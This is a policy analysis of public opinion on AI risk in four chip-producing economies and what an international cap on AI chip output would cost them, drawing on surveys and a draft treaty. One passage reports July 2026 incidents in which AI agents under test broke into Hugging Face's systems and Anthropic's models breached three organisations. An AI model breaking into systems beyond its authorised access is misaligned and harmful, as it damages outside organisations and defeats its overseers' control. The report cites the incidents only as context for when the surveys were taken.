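# Public opinion on AI risk in Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan

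## What a limit on AI chips would cost, and how public opinion could matter

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence might do, from lost jobs, fraud and surveillance to cyberattacks, new weapons and, at the extreme, systems that escape human control. People disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Many of those who take them seriously have focused on hardware as something governments could control. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing, but training and running the most capable systems takes large numbers of AI accelerators, chips built for those calculations, which only a few countries can make.

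Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan supply most of what goes into AI chips. If the world agreed to make fewer of them, firms in these four places would have to make much of the cut, and their elected governments would have to defend the losses to voters. Voters' reactions would depend on what they think of AI and how much they stand to lose.

### Four economies, one chip

American firms, especially Nvidia, design most accelerators. The chips are made on discs of very pure silicon, and two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make roughly half of the world's supply of these discs. Japanese firms also make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that goes on the disc, and Tokyo Electron builds most of the machines that apply and develop it. Printing the finest circuit patterns into the coating requires an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which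 only ASML, a Dutch company, makes.

AI chips are usually made in Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips designed by other firms, including about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the part of an accelerator that does the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic chip and supply data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US make HBM. SK Hynix has almost half of the market, according to the Nomura estimate in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a single package, which no other firm does at a comparable scale.

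Japan's position in the chip supply chain is the least visible of the four. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the points where inspectors could watch or stop the supply of accelerators, and it names TSMC, the three memory makers and ASML, but no Japanese firm. Japan's strength is spread across many materials and machines, which makes it less noticeable but not much easier to replace.

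### What a chip output limit would be

A chip output limit is an agreed ceiling on how many accelerators, or key parts for them, the industry may make in a given period. It differs from existing US export controls on advanced chips, which restrict who may buy them but don't cap total production.

Few people have proposed a limit on AI chips in any detail. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found caps on chip production in only two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that borrows from the treaty regime against chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is fuller and sets out a complete draft treaty. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute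 (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction.

The treaty permits a cap on AI chip production but does not require one. Under Article VI, its Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", and the treaty sets no figure. The limits are meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing any country from stockpiling enough chips to quit the treaty and race ahead. By default, production continues under monitoring, from the memory and logic factories through to final assembly. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until they can.

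Other provisions would affect the four producers at least as much. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of the whole Council, which would directly affect ASML and Tokyo Electron. The draft also restricts research into better ways of fabricating AI chips. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, although Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI might join later. Until then, South Korea or the Netherlands could speak if invited but could not vote. A country that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment, which for Taiwan or South Korea would mean losing the industry itself. Taiwan's diplomatic status is a further complication, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections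 through an agreement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without being a party to the underlying treaty.

The paper acknowledges that the political will for an agreement to limit AI chips does not exist, and that such an agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The proposal is useful here as a detailed example of what a government might have to persuade its public to accept.

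### What is at stake

In November 2025 South Korea exported $17.26 billion of chips, or 28.3% of its total exports, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's export figures hit record high for six consecutive months* (2025). In November 2026 it exported $62.98 billion, or 51.8% of the total, according to the official data in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Prices and volumes both rose, but the ministry's monthly figures do not separate the two. They also do not show how much of the total is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as noted in Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026).

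Taiwan's government expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, the fastest rate in almost half a century, and credits demand for AI (The Standard, *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate*, 2026). Electronic components and information technology made up nearly 80% of exports in the first nine months, according to the Singaporean bank DBS (UA.News, *DBS keeps Taiwan GDP growth forecast at 11.6% this year*). TSMC's market value was $2.1 trillion in October (The Standard, *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast*, 2026), about twice Taiwan's annual output.

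The Netherlands and Japan have less at stake. ASML reported sales of about €33 billion for 2025, in a Dutch economy of roughly €1.2 trillion. Japan's chip equipment makers sell about ¥5 trillion a year, in an economy of more than ¥600 trillion.

Suppose now that an agreement cut AI-related chip sales by one fifth. The table is arithmetic on round numbers, and no forecast.

| | Yearly sales taken as the base | One fifth of that | Share of GDP |
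|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's high-performance computing sales, about $127bn | $25bn | about 2.5% |
| South Korea | All chip exports, January–November 2026, about $440bn | $88bn | about 4.4% |
| Netherlands | All ASML sales in 2025, about €33bn | €6.6bn | about 0.5% |
| Japan | All chip-equipment sales, about ¥5tn | ¥1tn | under 0.2% |

The Taiwanese base is four times TSMC's third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion, multiplied by the 68% that came from high-performance computing. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives both numbers and notes that the category is broader than AI. Counting non-AI products makes the base too high, while leaving out the servers that Foxconn and others assemble makes it too low. For GDP, the table uses the government's February forecast of just over $1 trillion, from Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's GDP growth forecast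 raised to 7.71% for 2026* (2026). The boom has probably pushed the figure higher since.

The Korean base is 42% of the $1.05 trillion that the country exported in eleven months, set against an economy rounded to $2 trillion. Ekonomist's *Güney Kore'den tarihi rekor* (2026) gives 42% as the chip industry's share of exports in the first three quarters. The resulting 4.4% loss is on the high side because the base counts every chip, not only those used for AI. If half the chips went into AI systems, the loss would be 2.2%. The Dutch and Japanese figures are high for the same reason. All four rows also compare sales with GDP, which counts only the value added within a country. A Taiwanese server full of Korean memory adds far less to Taiwan's GDP than its price. The gap is small for SK Hynix because the company kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit.

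These estimates depend heavily on the year used. The same calculation for South Korea gives about 1.6% of GDP with 2025 figures, which include chip exports of $152.6 billion from January to November.

### Why the loss could be smaller, and who would bear it

The table assumes constant prices, but a cap would change them. If every supplier has to cut output at once, buyers cannot go elsewhere, so they bid against each other for the remaining chips. After a one-fifth cut in output, a 25% price rise would leave revenue unchanged, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Whether prices would rise that far depends on how buyers respond. If a 1% price rise reduces orders by less than 1%, a cap increases the industry's revenue. If it reduces orders by 2%, a one-fifth cut in output lowers revenue by about 11%.

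The current memory shortage suggests that buyers will pay a great deal. SK hynix's average prices for DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, rose by a high-twenties percentage in one quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The company says demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver, and SK hynix (2026) expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. However, supply in this market is still growing, though too slowly to meet demand, and nobody has yet seen how buyers would react to a deliberate cut.

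Three things could keep a limit on AI chips from raising prices. First, some producers might stay outside the agreement, and China has its own chip industry. Second, SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to long-term customers, so a limit in those years might lead to broken contracts before it led to higher prices. Third, and most seriously, an agreement might reduce demand along with supply. The MIRI draft would forbid the largest training runs, and a laboratory that is not allowed to train bigger models has less reason to outbid others for chips. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP that if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, for instance because laboratories slowed the development of new models, "chipmakers would feel it quickly" (*Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, The Straits Times,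 2026).

Higher prices would help Taiwan and South Korea, whose firms TSMC and SK Hynix sell chips, but not the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms ASML and Tokyo Electron sell the machines that make them. A chipmaker under a production limit would have little use for new capacity. Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* reports that TSMC has around 25 new factories in the works, all of which would need Dutch and Japanese machines. The Netherlands and Japan have the smallest entries in the table but could therefore lose a larger share of them. This is an inference from what the firms sell; no one has measured it.

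The cost of a limit also depends on how fast chip revenue was already growing. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, so if a limit cut the 2026 total by a fifth, revenue would still be some 15% higher than in 2025. Most of the cost would thus be lost growth, which is less visible than a factory closure. Shareholders would notice at once, though, because share prices already reflect that growth. The Korean share index rose by 6.63% on the day SK Hynix reported its results in October, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), and bad news could move it as far the other way. In Taiwan, shares and mutual funds make up nearly 30% of households' financial assets, so a fall in share prices would affect ordinary households. Chip workers would lose bonuses and the government would lose tax on profits. Foreign cloud companies would pay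 more for each chip, and domestic shoppers would also pay more to some degree. Taiwan's statisticians already attribute part of the rise in consumer prices to component shortages, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026).

### How voters limit a government, or free it

The standard model of such a negotiation is the two-level game, which the American political scientist Robert Putnam set out in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A government bargains with other governments while also needing the assent of those at home who can block the deal. Parliament can vote it down, and a ministry, an industry or an angry public can stop a signed deal from being carried out. Putnam called the set of deals that could pass at home the "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, and a government with a larger win-set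 has more options.

A narrow win-set, meaning that few agreements could win approval at home, can help a negotiator. A Korean negotiator who can truthfully say that the National Assembly would never pass a cut of one fifth may get a cut of one tenth instead, or compensation. Hostile public opinion could therefore change how countries share the cost of a chip agreement without preventing one.

In Putnam's model, people at home also compare an agreement with what would happen without it. For the four producers, the alternative might be the present boom. But if the United States and China had already made a deal, the producers might instead be shut out, because members of the MIRI treaty would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. A Taiwanese voter could reasonably reject the limit in the first situation and accept it in the second.

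Public opinion matters only as far as people act on it. Salience is the weight an issue carries when people vote, and it can differ from what they say in a survey. Someone may tell an interviewer that they favour strict rules for AI but choose a party for its policies on housing and pensions. When most people are like that, a government has passive consent to sign an agreement, meaning that few voters would punish it for signing. Active demand, which is rarer, exists when a government would lose votes by refusing to sign. It gives ministers a reason to start negotiations that they would otherwise leave to others.

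Passive public consent is probably enough for a cheap agreement, but it may not be for an expensive one. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in countries including Japan and the Netherlands, Pepper Culpepper found that organised business usually got the rules it wanted when voters paid little attention. Chip firms would read every line of a draft limit closely. If the public merely accepted it, ministers would hear mostly from the people with the most to lose.

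A survey would therefore have to show that the same people meet three conditions before anyone could conclude that voters give a government room to act. They would have to be worried about AI, or they would see no reason for a sacrifice. They would have to support binding rules, because many worried people prefer to leave the matter to companies, or distrust the state more than they distrust AI. And they would have to accept the cost while knowing roughly what it is. If 70% of a population meets each condition, the share that meets all three could be as low as 10%, so high percentages from three separate polls don't show that most people meet all three.

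Whether the public would accept the cost is by far the hardest thing to establish. A question about whether the government should regulate AI more strictly doesn't mention any loss, so people could answer yes and still firmly oppose a smaller chip industry. A useful question would state how large the loss would be, who would bear it, whether rival producers would face the same limit, and what would happen if the country didn't take part.

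## The same questions put to Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands

The large international surveys about AI measure whether people worry about it, whom they trust to regulate it and whether they want rules at all. They have no questions about limits on chips or what people would give up for such limits. Because people in every country answer the same questions, the results allow comparisons that separate national polls do not. Two of these surveys cover Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands in some detail, but neither covers Taiwan.

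### Two surveys, one by telephone and one online

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, ran the more reliable of the two surveys. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and compares them with separate surveys of Americans. In Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, Pew telephoned people at random. These are therefore probability samples, so statisticians can estimate their error. With an average of about 1,180 people per country, the margin of error is roughly three points either way for one country, and four or five for the gap between two.

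The other survey comes from the University of Melbourne, funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, just over 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents came from online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, and the researchers matched them to each country's population by age, gender and region. Seventeen of the countries, including these three, had also taken part in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so the Melbourne survey can show change over time.

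The telephone rows in the table show Pew's percentages. The online rows show Melbourne's average scores, with the 2022 score in brackets. Worry is scored from 1 to 5 and the other measures from 1 to 7. A higher score on benefits against risks means a more favourable view of AI.

| Survey | Measure | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | More concerned than excited | 34% | 28% | 16% |
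| Telephone | Equally concerned and excited | 48% | 55% | 61% |
| Telephone | More excited than concerned | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| Telephone | Trust own country to regulate AI | 68% | 41% | 55% |
| Telephone | Trust the EU to regulate AI | 68% | 43% | 53% |
| Telephone | Trust the US to regulate AI | 35% | 41% | 58% |
| Telephone | Trust China to regulate AI | 25% | 7% | 21% |
| Online | Worry about AI | 3.0 (2.4) | 3.1 (2.8) | 3.0 (2.8) |
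| Online | Willingness to rely on AI | 3.6 (4.0) | 3.3 (4.0) | 4.1 (4.1) |
| Online | Benefits against risks | 3.5 (4.0) | 4.0 (4.3) | 4.4 (4.4) |
| Online | Adequacy of present safeguards | 3.7 (3.7) | 3.5 (3.3) | 4.0 (3.4) |

### Similar worry, different hopes

In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), interviewers asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The Dutch were the most worried of the three publics, with 34% mainly concerned, equal to the median of the 25 countries surveyed. South Koreans were the least worried, with 16% mainly concerned, the lowest share in any of those countries.

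South Korea also has the largest share of any country who are equally concerned and excited, though. Adding this group to the mainly concerned nearly closes the gap, with 82% of the Dutch, 83% of the Japanese and 77% of South Koreans at least as concerned as excited.

The Melbourne scores fit that reading, since average worry is almost identical in the three countries. The countries differ much more in how much good people expect from AI. When people weigh benefits against risks, South Koreans score 4.4, above the middle of the scale, the Japanese are at the middle, and the Dutch are below it at 3.5. It could therefore be harder to win support for a limit in South Korea than the level of worry alone suggests, because people who expect a lot from AI would lose something even if they had no stake in the chip industry.

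Older people are more concerned than younger people in Japan and the Netherlands, but Pew found no significant age gap in South Korea. In Japan, 38% of people aged 50 and over are mainly concerned, against 14% of those under 35. The Dutch figures are 41% and 26%. Older Japanese people vote more often than younger ones, so Japanese voters are probably somewhat more worried than Japanese adults overall.

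In South Korea, 52% of people under 35 have heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. South Koreans who have heard a lot are also more likely to be mainly excited about it (39%) than those who have heard a little (19%). Age may explain part of this correlation, but it suggests that low concern in South Korea is not simply a result of people having heard too little about AI to be afraid of it.

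### How worried is Japan?

Survey results for Japan depend heavily on the wording of the question. Pew found that 28% of Japanese adults are mainly concerned. Gillespie and colleagues asked people how worried they felt and counted anyone at least moderately worried as worried. Their average score for Japan is 3.1. They publish both averages and percentages for Brazil, where the average was 2.6 in 2022, when half of people felt worried, and 3.2 in 2024, when 75% did. If the same relation holds in Japan, a score of 3.1 means that about 70% are worried.

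The polling company Ipsos uses a third method in its yearly AI Monitor, asking people whether they agree with statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence". Fewer than a third of Japanese respondents reportedly agree that such products make them nervous. So estimates of the share of Japanese people who are worried range from 28% to about 70%, depending on the poll.

These figures can all be right. Someone who is moderately worried about AI and just as excited counts as worried in the Melbourne survey but falls into the middle group in Pew's. Pew's question measures which feeling is stronger, so it misses worry in people who are at least as excited as they are worried. The Melbourne question measures worry alone but sets a low bar for counting someone as worried. Ipsos asks about products and services, which might make people think of a translation app before a weapon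 or a cyberattack.

None of the three questions is about the dangers that would justify a limit on chips. A person may be relaxed about AI in daily life and still fear that a government or company will lose control of a very capable system. Worry about fake videos or jobs also doesn't imply a wish for fewer AI chips. The surveys therefore measure a general mood, and support for a particular policy can at best be inferred from it.

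The same reasoning resolves an apparent contradiction in the South Korean results. Ipsos (2026) reports that 74% of South Koreans are excited about AI, close to Indonesia (76%) and not far behind China (83%). Pew found only 22% mainly excited, but another 61% were equally excited and concerned. Together, 83% were at least as excited as concerned, so the two results are compatible. Ipsos also asks about excitement and nervousness separately, and many people say yes to both. In India, 79% are excited and 63% are nervous, so at least 42% must be both. The 74% figure for South Korea therefore shows little about how many South Koreans also have fears about AI.

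### Who answers, and how

The type of sample also affects the results. Online panels leave out people who rarely or never use the internet, and Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI. Panels also tend to attract educated people. Half of the overall Melbourne sample had been to university, and in about half of Pew's countries less educated people were more likely to be concerned. Both biases should make online surveys show less concern about AI than telephone surveys. Melbourne still found more worry than Pew, so the difference in wording must have affected the results more than the difference in samples, at least for this question.

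Matching by age removes only part of the problem. A 75-year-old who has joined a survey panel probably uses computers more than most people of that age, and so may be less wary of AI. The effect would be largest in Japan, which has the widest age gap in concern of the three countries.

People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995), the best-known evidence for this, compared secondary school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often, and the Americans chose the extremes more often. These differences were generally too small to change comparisons of averages.

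Such a habit may explain several results for Japan. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which charts Ipsos data from 2025, describes Japan as having some of the lowest agreement rates across eight statements, including ones about trust, excitement and nervousness. People who agree less than others both that AI excites them and that it makes them nervous may be indifferent to it, or slow to agree with any statement. Japanese respondents also chose "not sure" more often than the others in Pew's questions about regulators. On the EU, 37% were not sure, compared with 24% in South Korea and 9% in the Netherlands.

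Japan also has the highest share of people who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, at 53%. But in the Melbourne study's 2024 results, it has the lowest self-rated knowledge of AI among the 17 countries. These results are compatible, because people can hear a lot about something without understanding it.

Comparisons within one country, including changes over time, are safer because a habit of answering cautiously affects every answer in roughly the same way. Willingness to rely on AI fell in Japan from 4.0 in 2022 to 3.3 in 2024, the largest fall among the 17 countries. Worry in the Netherlands rose from 2.4 to 3.0, tying with Brazil and Estonia for the largest rise. In South Korea, trust and the perceived balance of benefits and risks hardly changed, and worry rose only slightly. Cultural habits do not change that much in two years, although a different mix of panel members could explain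 some of these changes.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

A government that accepted a limit on chips would be asking voters to trust its judgement about AI. Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the Netherlands, 68% trusted it and 21% did not. In South Korea the split was 55% to 29%, and in Japan it was 41% to 39%, with 21% not sure. Among people with an opinion, the share who trusted their country was 76% in the Netherlands, 65% in South Korea and 51% in Japan, so caution about answering explains only a small part of Japan's low score.

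The people with the most reason to want a limit trust their governments least. In all three countries those who are mainly concerned about AI are less likely than the mainly excited to trust their own country to regulate it:

| Trust own country to regulate AI | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the mainly concerned | 62% | 32% | 40% |
| Among the equally concerned and excited | 68% | 42% | 55% |
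| Among the mainly excited | 85% | 52% | 66% |

Multiplying each group's size by its level of trust gives an estimate of the share of all adults who are mainly concerned about AI and also trust their country to regulate it. That share is about 21% in the Netherlands, 9% in Japan and 6% in South Korea. If we also count people who are equally concerned and excited, the shares rise to 54%, 32% and 40%, a majority only in the Netherlands. These estimates use rounded figures and could be off by a point or two.

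Trust of this kind does not imply support for binding rules. Some people may want strict rules but doubt that the state can enforce them, while others may trust the state because they expect it to leave AI alone. The enthusiasm of the mainly excited suggests that at least some trust rests on that expectation, since people who want AI to spread quickly have little reason to want a strict regulator. The 54% for the Netherlands is therefore better read as the share of people a Dutch government could hope to persuade than as the share who already support binding rules.

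Pew also surveyed South Korea at an unusual time, while President Yoon Suk Yeol was facing removal over his declaration of martial law. The Constitutional Court dismissed him on 4 April 2025. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI in most of the places they studied. All three countries have changed their head of government since the survey, so both the level of trust and who holds it may have changed.

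An international limit on AI would need a foreign regulator, so public trust in foreign regulators matters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, described earlier, would start with a council of two members, the United States and China. The Japanese public would find that hard to accept, since only 7% trust China to regulate AI effectively and 73% do not. The share who trust it a lot rounds to zero. In South Korea, 58% trust the United States but only 21% trust China. Most Dutch people distrust both the United States (56%, against 35% who trust it) and China (65%, against 25%).

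Pew asked how well a country would regulate AI in general. A treaty with inspections would not depend on people's trust in Chinese regulators, and governments have often signed arms agreements with states that their citizens distrusted. Still, a minister defending a limit in Tokyo would need to show that inspectors could verify China's compliance, because few voters would trust China to comply.

In the Netherlands and Japan, people on the right are more likely than those on the left to trust the United States to regulate AI. The figures are 42% against 26% in the Netherlands and 45% against 30% in Japan. A limit that came mainly from Washington would therefore be more popular on the right in both countries, although many on the right would also dislike a cut in industrial output.

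The EU does best on trust to regulate AI. The Dutch trust it as much as they trust their own country, and South Koreans trust it almost as much as theirs. In Japan 43% trust the EU and 21% do not, a better balance than Japan itself gets. In the Netherlands 85% of people on the left and 61% on the right trust the EU on AI, as do 60% of people with a favourable view of the Party for Freedom, a right-wing populist party hostile to European integration. A Dutch government that accepted a limit as part of a European decision would thus have support across the spectrum for the regulator, though not necessarily for the limit.

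### Support for rules

Clear majorities in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands support international laws on AI in principle, as they do in all 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed. Across those countries, 70% of people said AI needs regulation. International laws had the most support (76%), followed by joint regulation by government and industry (71%) and national government regulation (69%).

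The question about international laws is the closest either survey comes to a limit on chip output, which would have to be an international rule. It is still far from that subject, because "international laws" could mean a treaty against AI weapons, a common standard for labelling fake images or a shared safety test. People agreed most about misinformation, with 87% wanting laws against AI-generated misinformation. The question about regulation also didn't mention any downsides.

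Across the 47 countries, 43% of people considered the present rules adequate. The average rating for the adequacy of safeguards was 3.5 in Japan and 3.7 in the Netherlands, both below the middle of the scale. In South Korea it rose from 3.4 to 4.0, by far the largest increase among the 17 countries with earlier figures. These opinions may reflect little knowledge of the law, however, because most respondents did not know of any law or policy that applied to AI. Gillespie and colleagues found no difference on this point between countries under the EU's AI Act and other advanced economies, but they note that their fieldwork ended before the Act's first obligations applied on 2 February 2025.

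For a government considering a limit, dissatisfaction with present rules is a reason to act, but South Korea's rising satisfaction could be a reason to leave things as they are. Neither finding shows whether people would regard a cut in chip output as the kind of rule they had in mind.

### The missing fourth country

Neither survey covers Taiwan. It is not among Pew's 25 countries, and the Melbourne survey's Chinese sample was limited to the mainland, excluding Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The ten Asia-Pacific markets that Ipsos compares in its commentary on the 2026 AI Monitor do not include Taiwan either.

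The World Risk Poll, which Gallup carries out for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, is the exception. The first edition, in 2019, had 154,195 respondents in 142 countries (The Next Web, *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*, 2020). Interviewers asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. According to Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*, fewer than 25% of people in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea expected mostly harm, compared with 51.8% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 35.9% in Britain.

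Lloyd's Register Foundation asked about AI again in 2021 and published the results in *A Digital World* (2022). By then 70% of South Koreans expected AI to mostly help and 15% expected it to mostly harm, according to the foundation's *South Koreans most positive about impact of AI according to new research*. Worldwide, 39% expected it to mostly help. Eastern Asia was the most optimistic region, with 57% expecting it to mostly help and 13% expecting it to mostly harm, according to the foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*.

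On the one question that allows a comparison, Taiwan's answers were similar to those of Japan and South Korea and unlike those of the larger Western countries. This is weak evidence about Taiwan today, because the 2019 poll came three years before ChatGPT, when few people had used a system that could hold a conversation, and its wording would have made many people think of robots. But its 20-year horizon is better than Pew's "daily life" at getting people to think about what AI might become. South Korean optimism looks durable, as it appears in random-sample surveys from 2019, 2021 and 2025, the last of them by Pew.

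### Opinion before July 2026

All of this fieldwork appears to predate the security incidents of July 2026. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Pew finished its interviews in the three countries more than a year before these incidents, and the Melbourne researchers finished theirs earlier still. Ipsos published the 2025 edition of its monitor in June 2025, so the 2026 edition probably also uses interviews from before July.

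Pew's American data give some idea of how fast opinion was changing until then. In June 2025, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A year later, although AI systems had become far more capable, the figure was 52%, up from 37% in 2021, according to SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026). The change was larger among young adults, whose worry kept rising while their excitement fell, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026). If opinion in the three producer countries followed the American pattern, the 2025 figures would have been a fair guide to it up to the summer of 2026.

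The incidents may have changed that, but the American survey cannot show it because its interviews ended on 28 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Pew also ran a new round of its international survey in spring 2026, according to a methodology note from Pew Research Center (2026). If that round repeated the questions on AI, it would show how opinion in other countries had changed in a year, but it too was done before July.

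Past experience suggests that opinion can move quickly when something dramatic happens. Between 2022 and 2024, as chatbots spread to offices and schools, worry about AI rose about three times as much in the Netherlands as in South Korea. An attack by AI agents might affect opinion in the three countries just as unequally.

The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, and just over a third placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. Fewer named immigration or energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The one-third figure is an average across all 15 countries, so it doesn't show how much the issue matters to Japanese voters.

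## South Korea: excited about AI, worried about jobs

In 2026, Ipsos found that 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI, but 55% thought it would make the job market worse and only 14% expected an improvement. People in China, India and Thailand were more hopeful about their own work than about jobs in general, while worry about the wider job market was much stronger in South Korea.

Voters who fear for their jobs might want AI to slow down, for example through a limit on chips. Or they might want AI to go ahead while the state taxes the winners and supports the losers, in which case a limit would cost them money they hope to share. Korean surveys from 2025 and 2026 point mostly to the second view, although none of the pollsters offered slower AI as an answer.

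### Growth for the country, doubt at home

The government-funded Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) asked 2,067 people aged 15 to 69 what AI would change over the next ten years. According to The Korea Times' *AI transition to benefit Korean economy* (2026), 65.7% expected the economy to grow, but only 24.5% expected their household finances to improve. Segye Ilbo's *국민 66% “AI로 韓 경제 성장할 것* reports that 28.4% thought their own work would gain value, and 71.1% expected a wider gap in wealth and pay.

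KISDI also questioned 62 experts. They were more confident than the public about growth, which 85.5% expected, but more pessimistic about how the benefits would be shared. Almost all (96.8%) expected wider gaps in income and wealth, and 83.9% expected more social conflict.

Koreans sound much more hopeful when pollsters ask about AI in general. Hankook Research's *인공지능에 대한 관심 및 발전 체감도, 미래 변화 인식에 대한 조사* (2025) reports that 76% of 1,000 adults surveyed online in June 2025 agreed that AI would raise the quality of life. In a KISDI survey, only 41.1% said it would do so for themselves and their families. Hankook Research asked people to agree or disagree with a statement and offered no neutral option, which tends to produce more agreement. But the gap is wide enough that many people probably do expect AI to improve life for others.

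Many South Koreans feel both hope and fear about AI. In the Hankook survey, 79% felt hope about recent advances in AI and 60% felt fear, so at least 39% felt both. The fear was mostly mild, since only 12% felt it "very much". Similarly, 81% agreed that AI would be a new engine of growth for the Korean economy and 68% that it would widen the gap between rich and poor, so at least 49% believed both.

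Economists at the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government think tank, have similar expectations to the public. In a July 2026 report, summarised in Segye Ilbo's *생성형 AI, 향후 10년간 총요소생산성 1.5~3.5%P 늘리지만...일자리 연간 25만6000개 감소*, they estimated that generative AI would raise the economy's overall productivity by 1.5% to 3.5% over ten years. They also forecast that by the end of that period it would be eliminating about 256,000 jobs a year, mainly in professional, office and sales work.

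### Who is afraid, and of what

Older Koreans are more likely to feel afraid of AI, but younger ones are more likely to expect it to take their jobs. The first two rows of the table come from Hankook Research. The third comes from an October 2025 survey of 1,000 workers that the pollster Global Research ran for Workplace Gapjil 119, a civic group that campaigns against abuse by employers. OhmyNews' *직장인 2명 중 1명, "인공지능(AI)이 내 일자리 뺏을 것* and Segye Ilbo's *공부 잘하면 안전하다? 천만에”… AI가 먼저 뺏을 의외의 일자리* give the survey's results by age, but not for workers over 60.

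| | Under 30 | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60s | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel fear about advances in AI | 46% | 55% | 60% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Agree that AI will be a new engine of growth | 66% | 79% | 77% | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| Workers who expect AI to replace them | 58% | 49% | 47% | 43% | – | – |

Each age group in the Hankook survey has only 140 to 200 people, so differences of a few points between neighbouring groups mean little. The 20-point gap in fear between the youngest and the oldest is too large to be chance. The telephone survey by Pew Research Center found no significant age gap in South Korea, but it measured the balance between hope and fear. That balance can be similar across ages because older people in the Hankook survey were more hopeful as well as more fearful, with 86% of those over 70 feeling hopeful compared with 78% of those under 30.

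Many older people have retired, so their fear must be partly about things other than work. In Hankook Research's survey, which did not ask about jobs, 77% of respondents expected more invasions of privacy and 59% expected human abilities to decline. Women were more likely than men both to feel fear (66% against 54%) and to see AI as an engine of growth (85% against 78%).

Across all ages, 48.2% of the workers in the Gapjil 119 survey expected AI to replace them. Surveys that ask vaguer questions find more South Koreans worried about their jobs. In a June 2025 survey of 1,000 internet users, 67% agreed that they were afraid AI "could someday eliminate my job", compared with 45% in the United States and 47% in China, according to S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). But fewer than one in six South Koreans agreed strongly, compared with about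 one in three Indians.

Few expected to be replaced immediately. Segye Ilbo reports that 36.3% thought AI would replace them in three to five years and 41.1% thought it would take longer. These must be shares of the 48.2% who expected to be replaced, because they add up to more than that. Workers in their twenties, people on temporary or other non-regular contracts, and those earning less than 3 million won a month (roughly $2,000) were more likely to expect it within two years.

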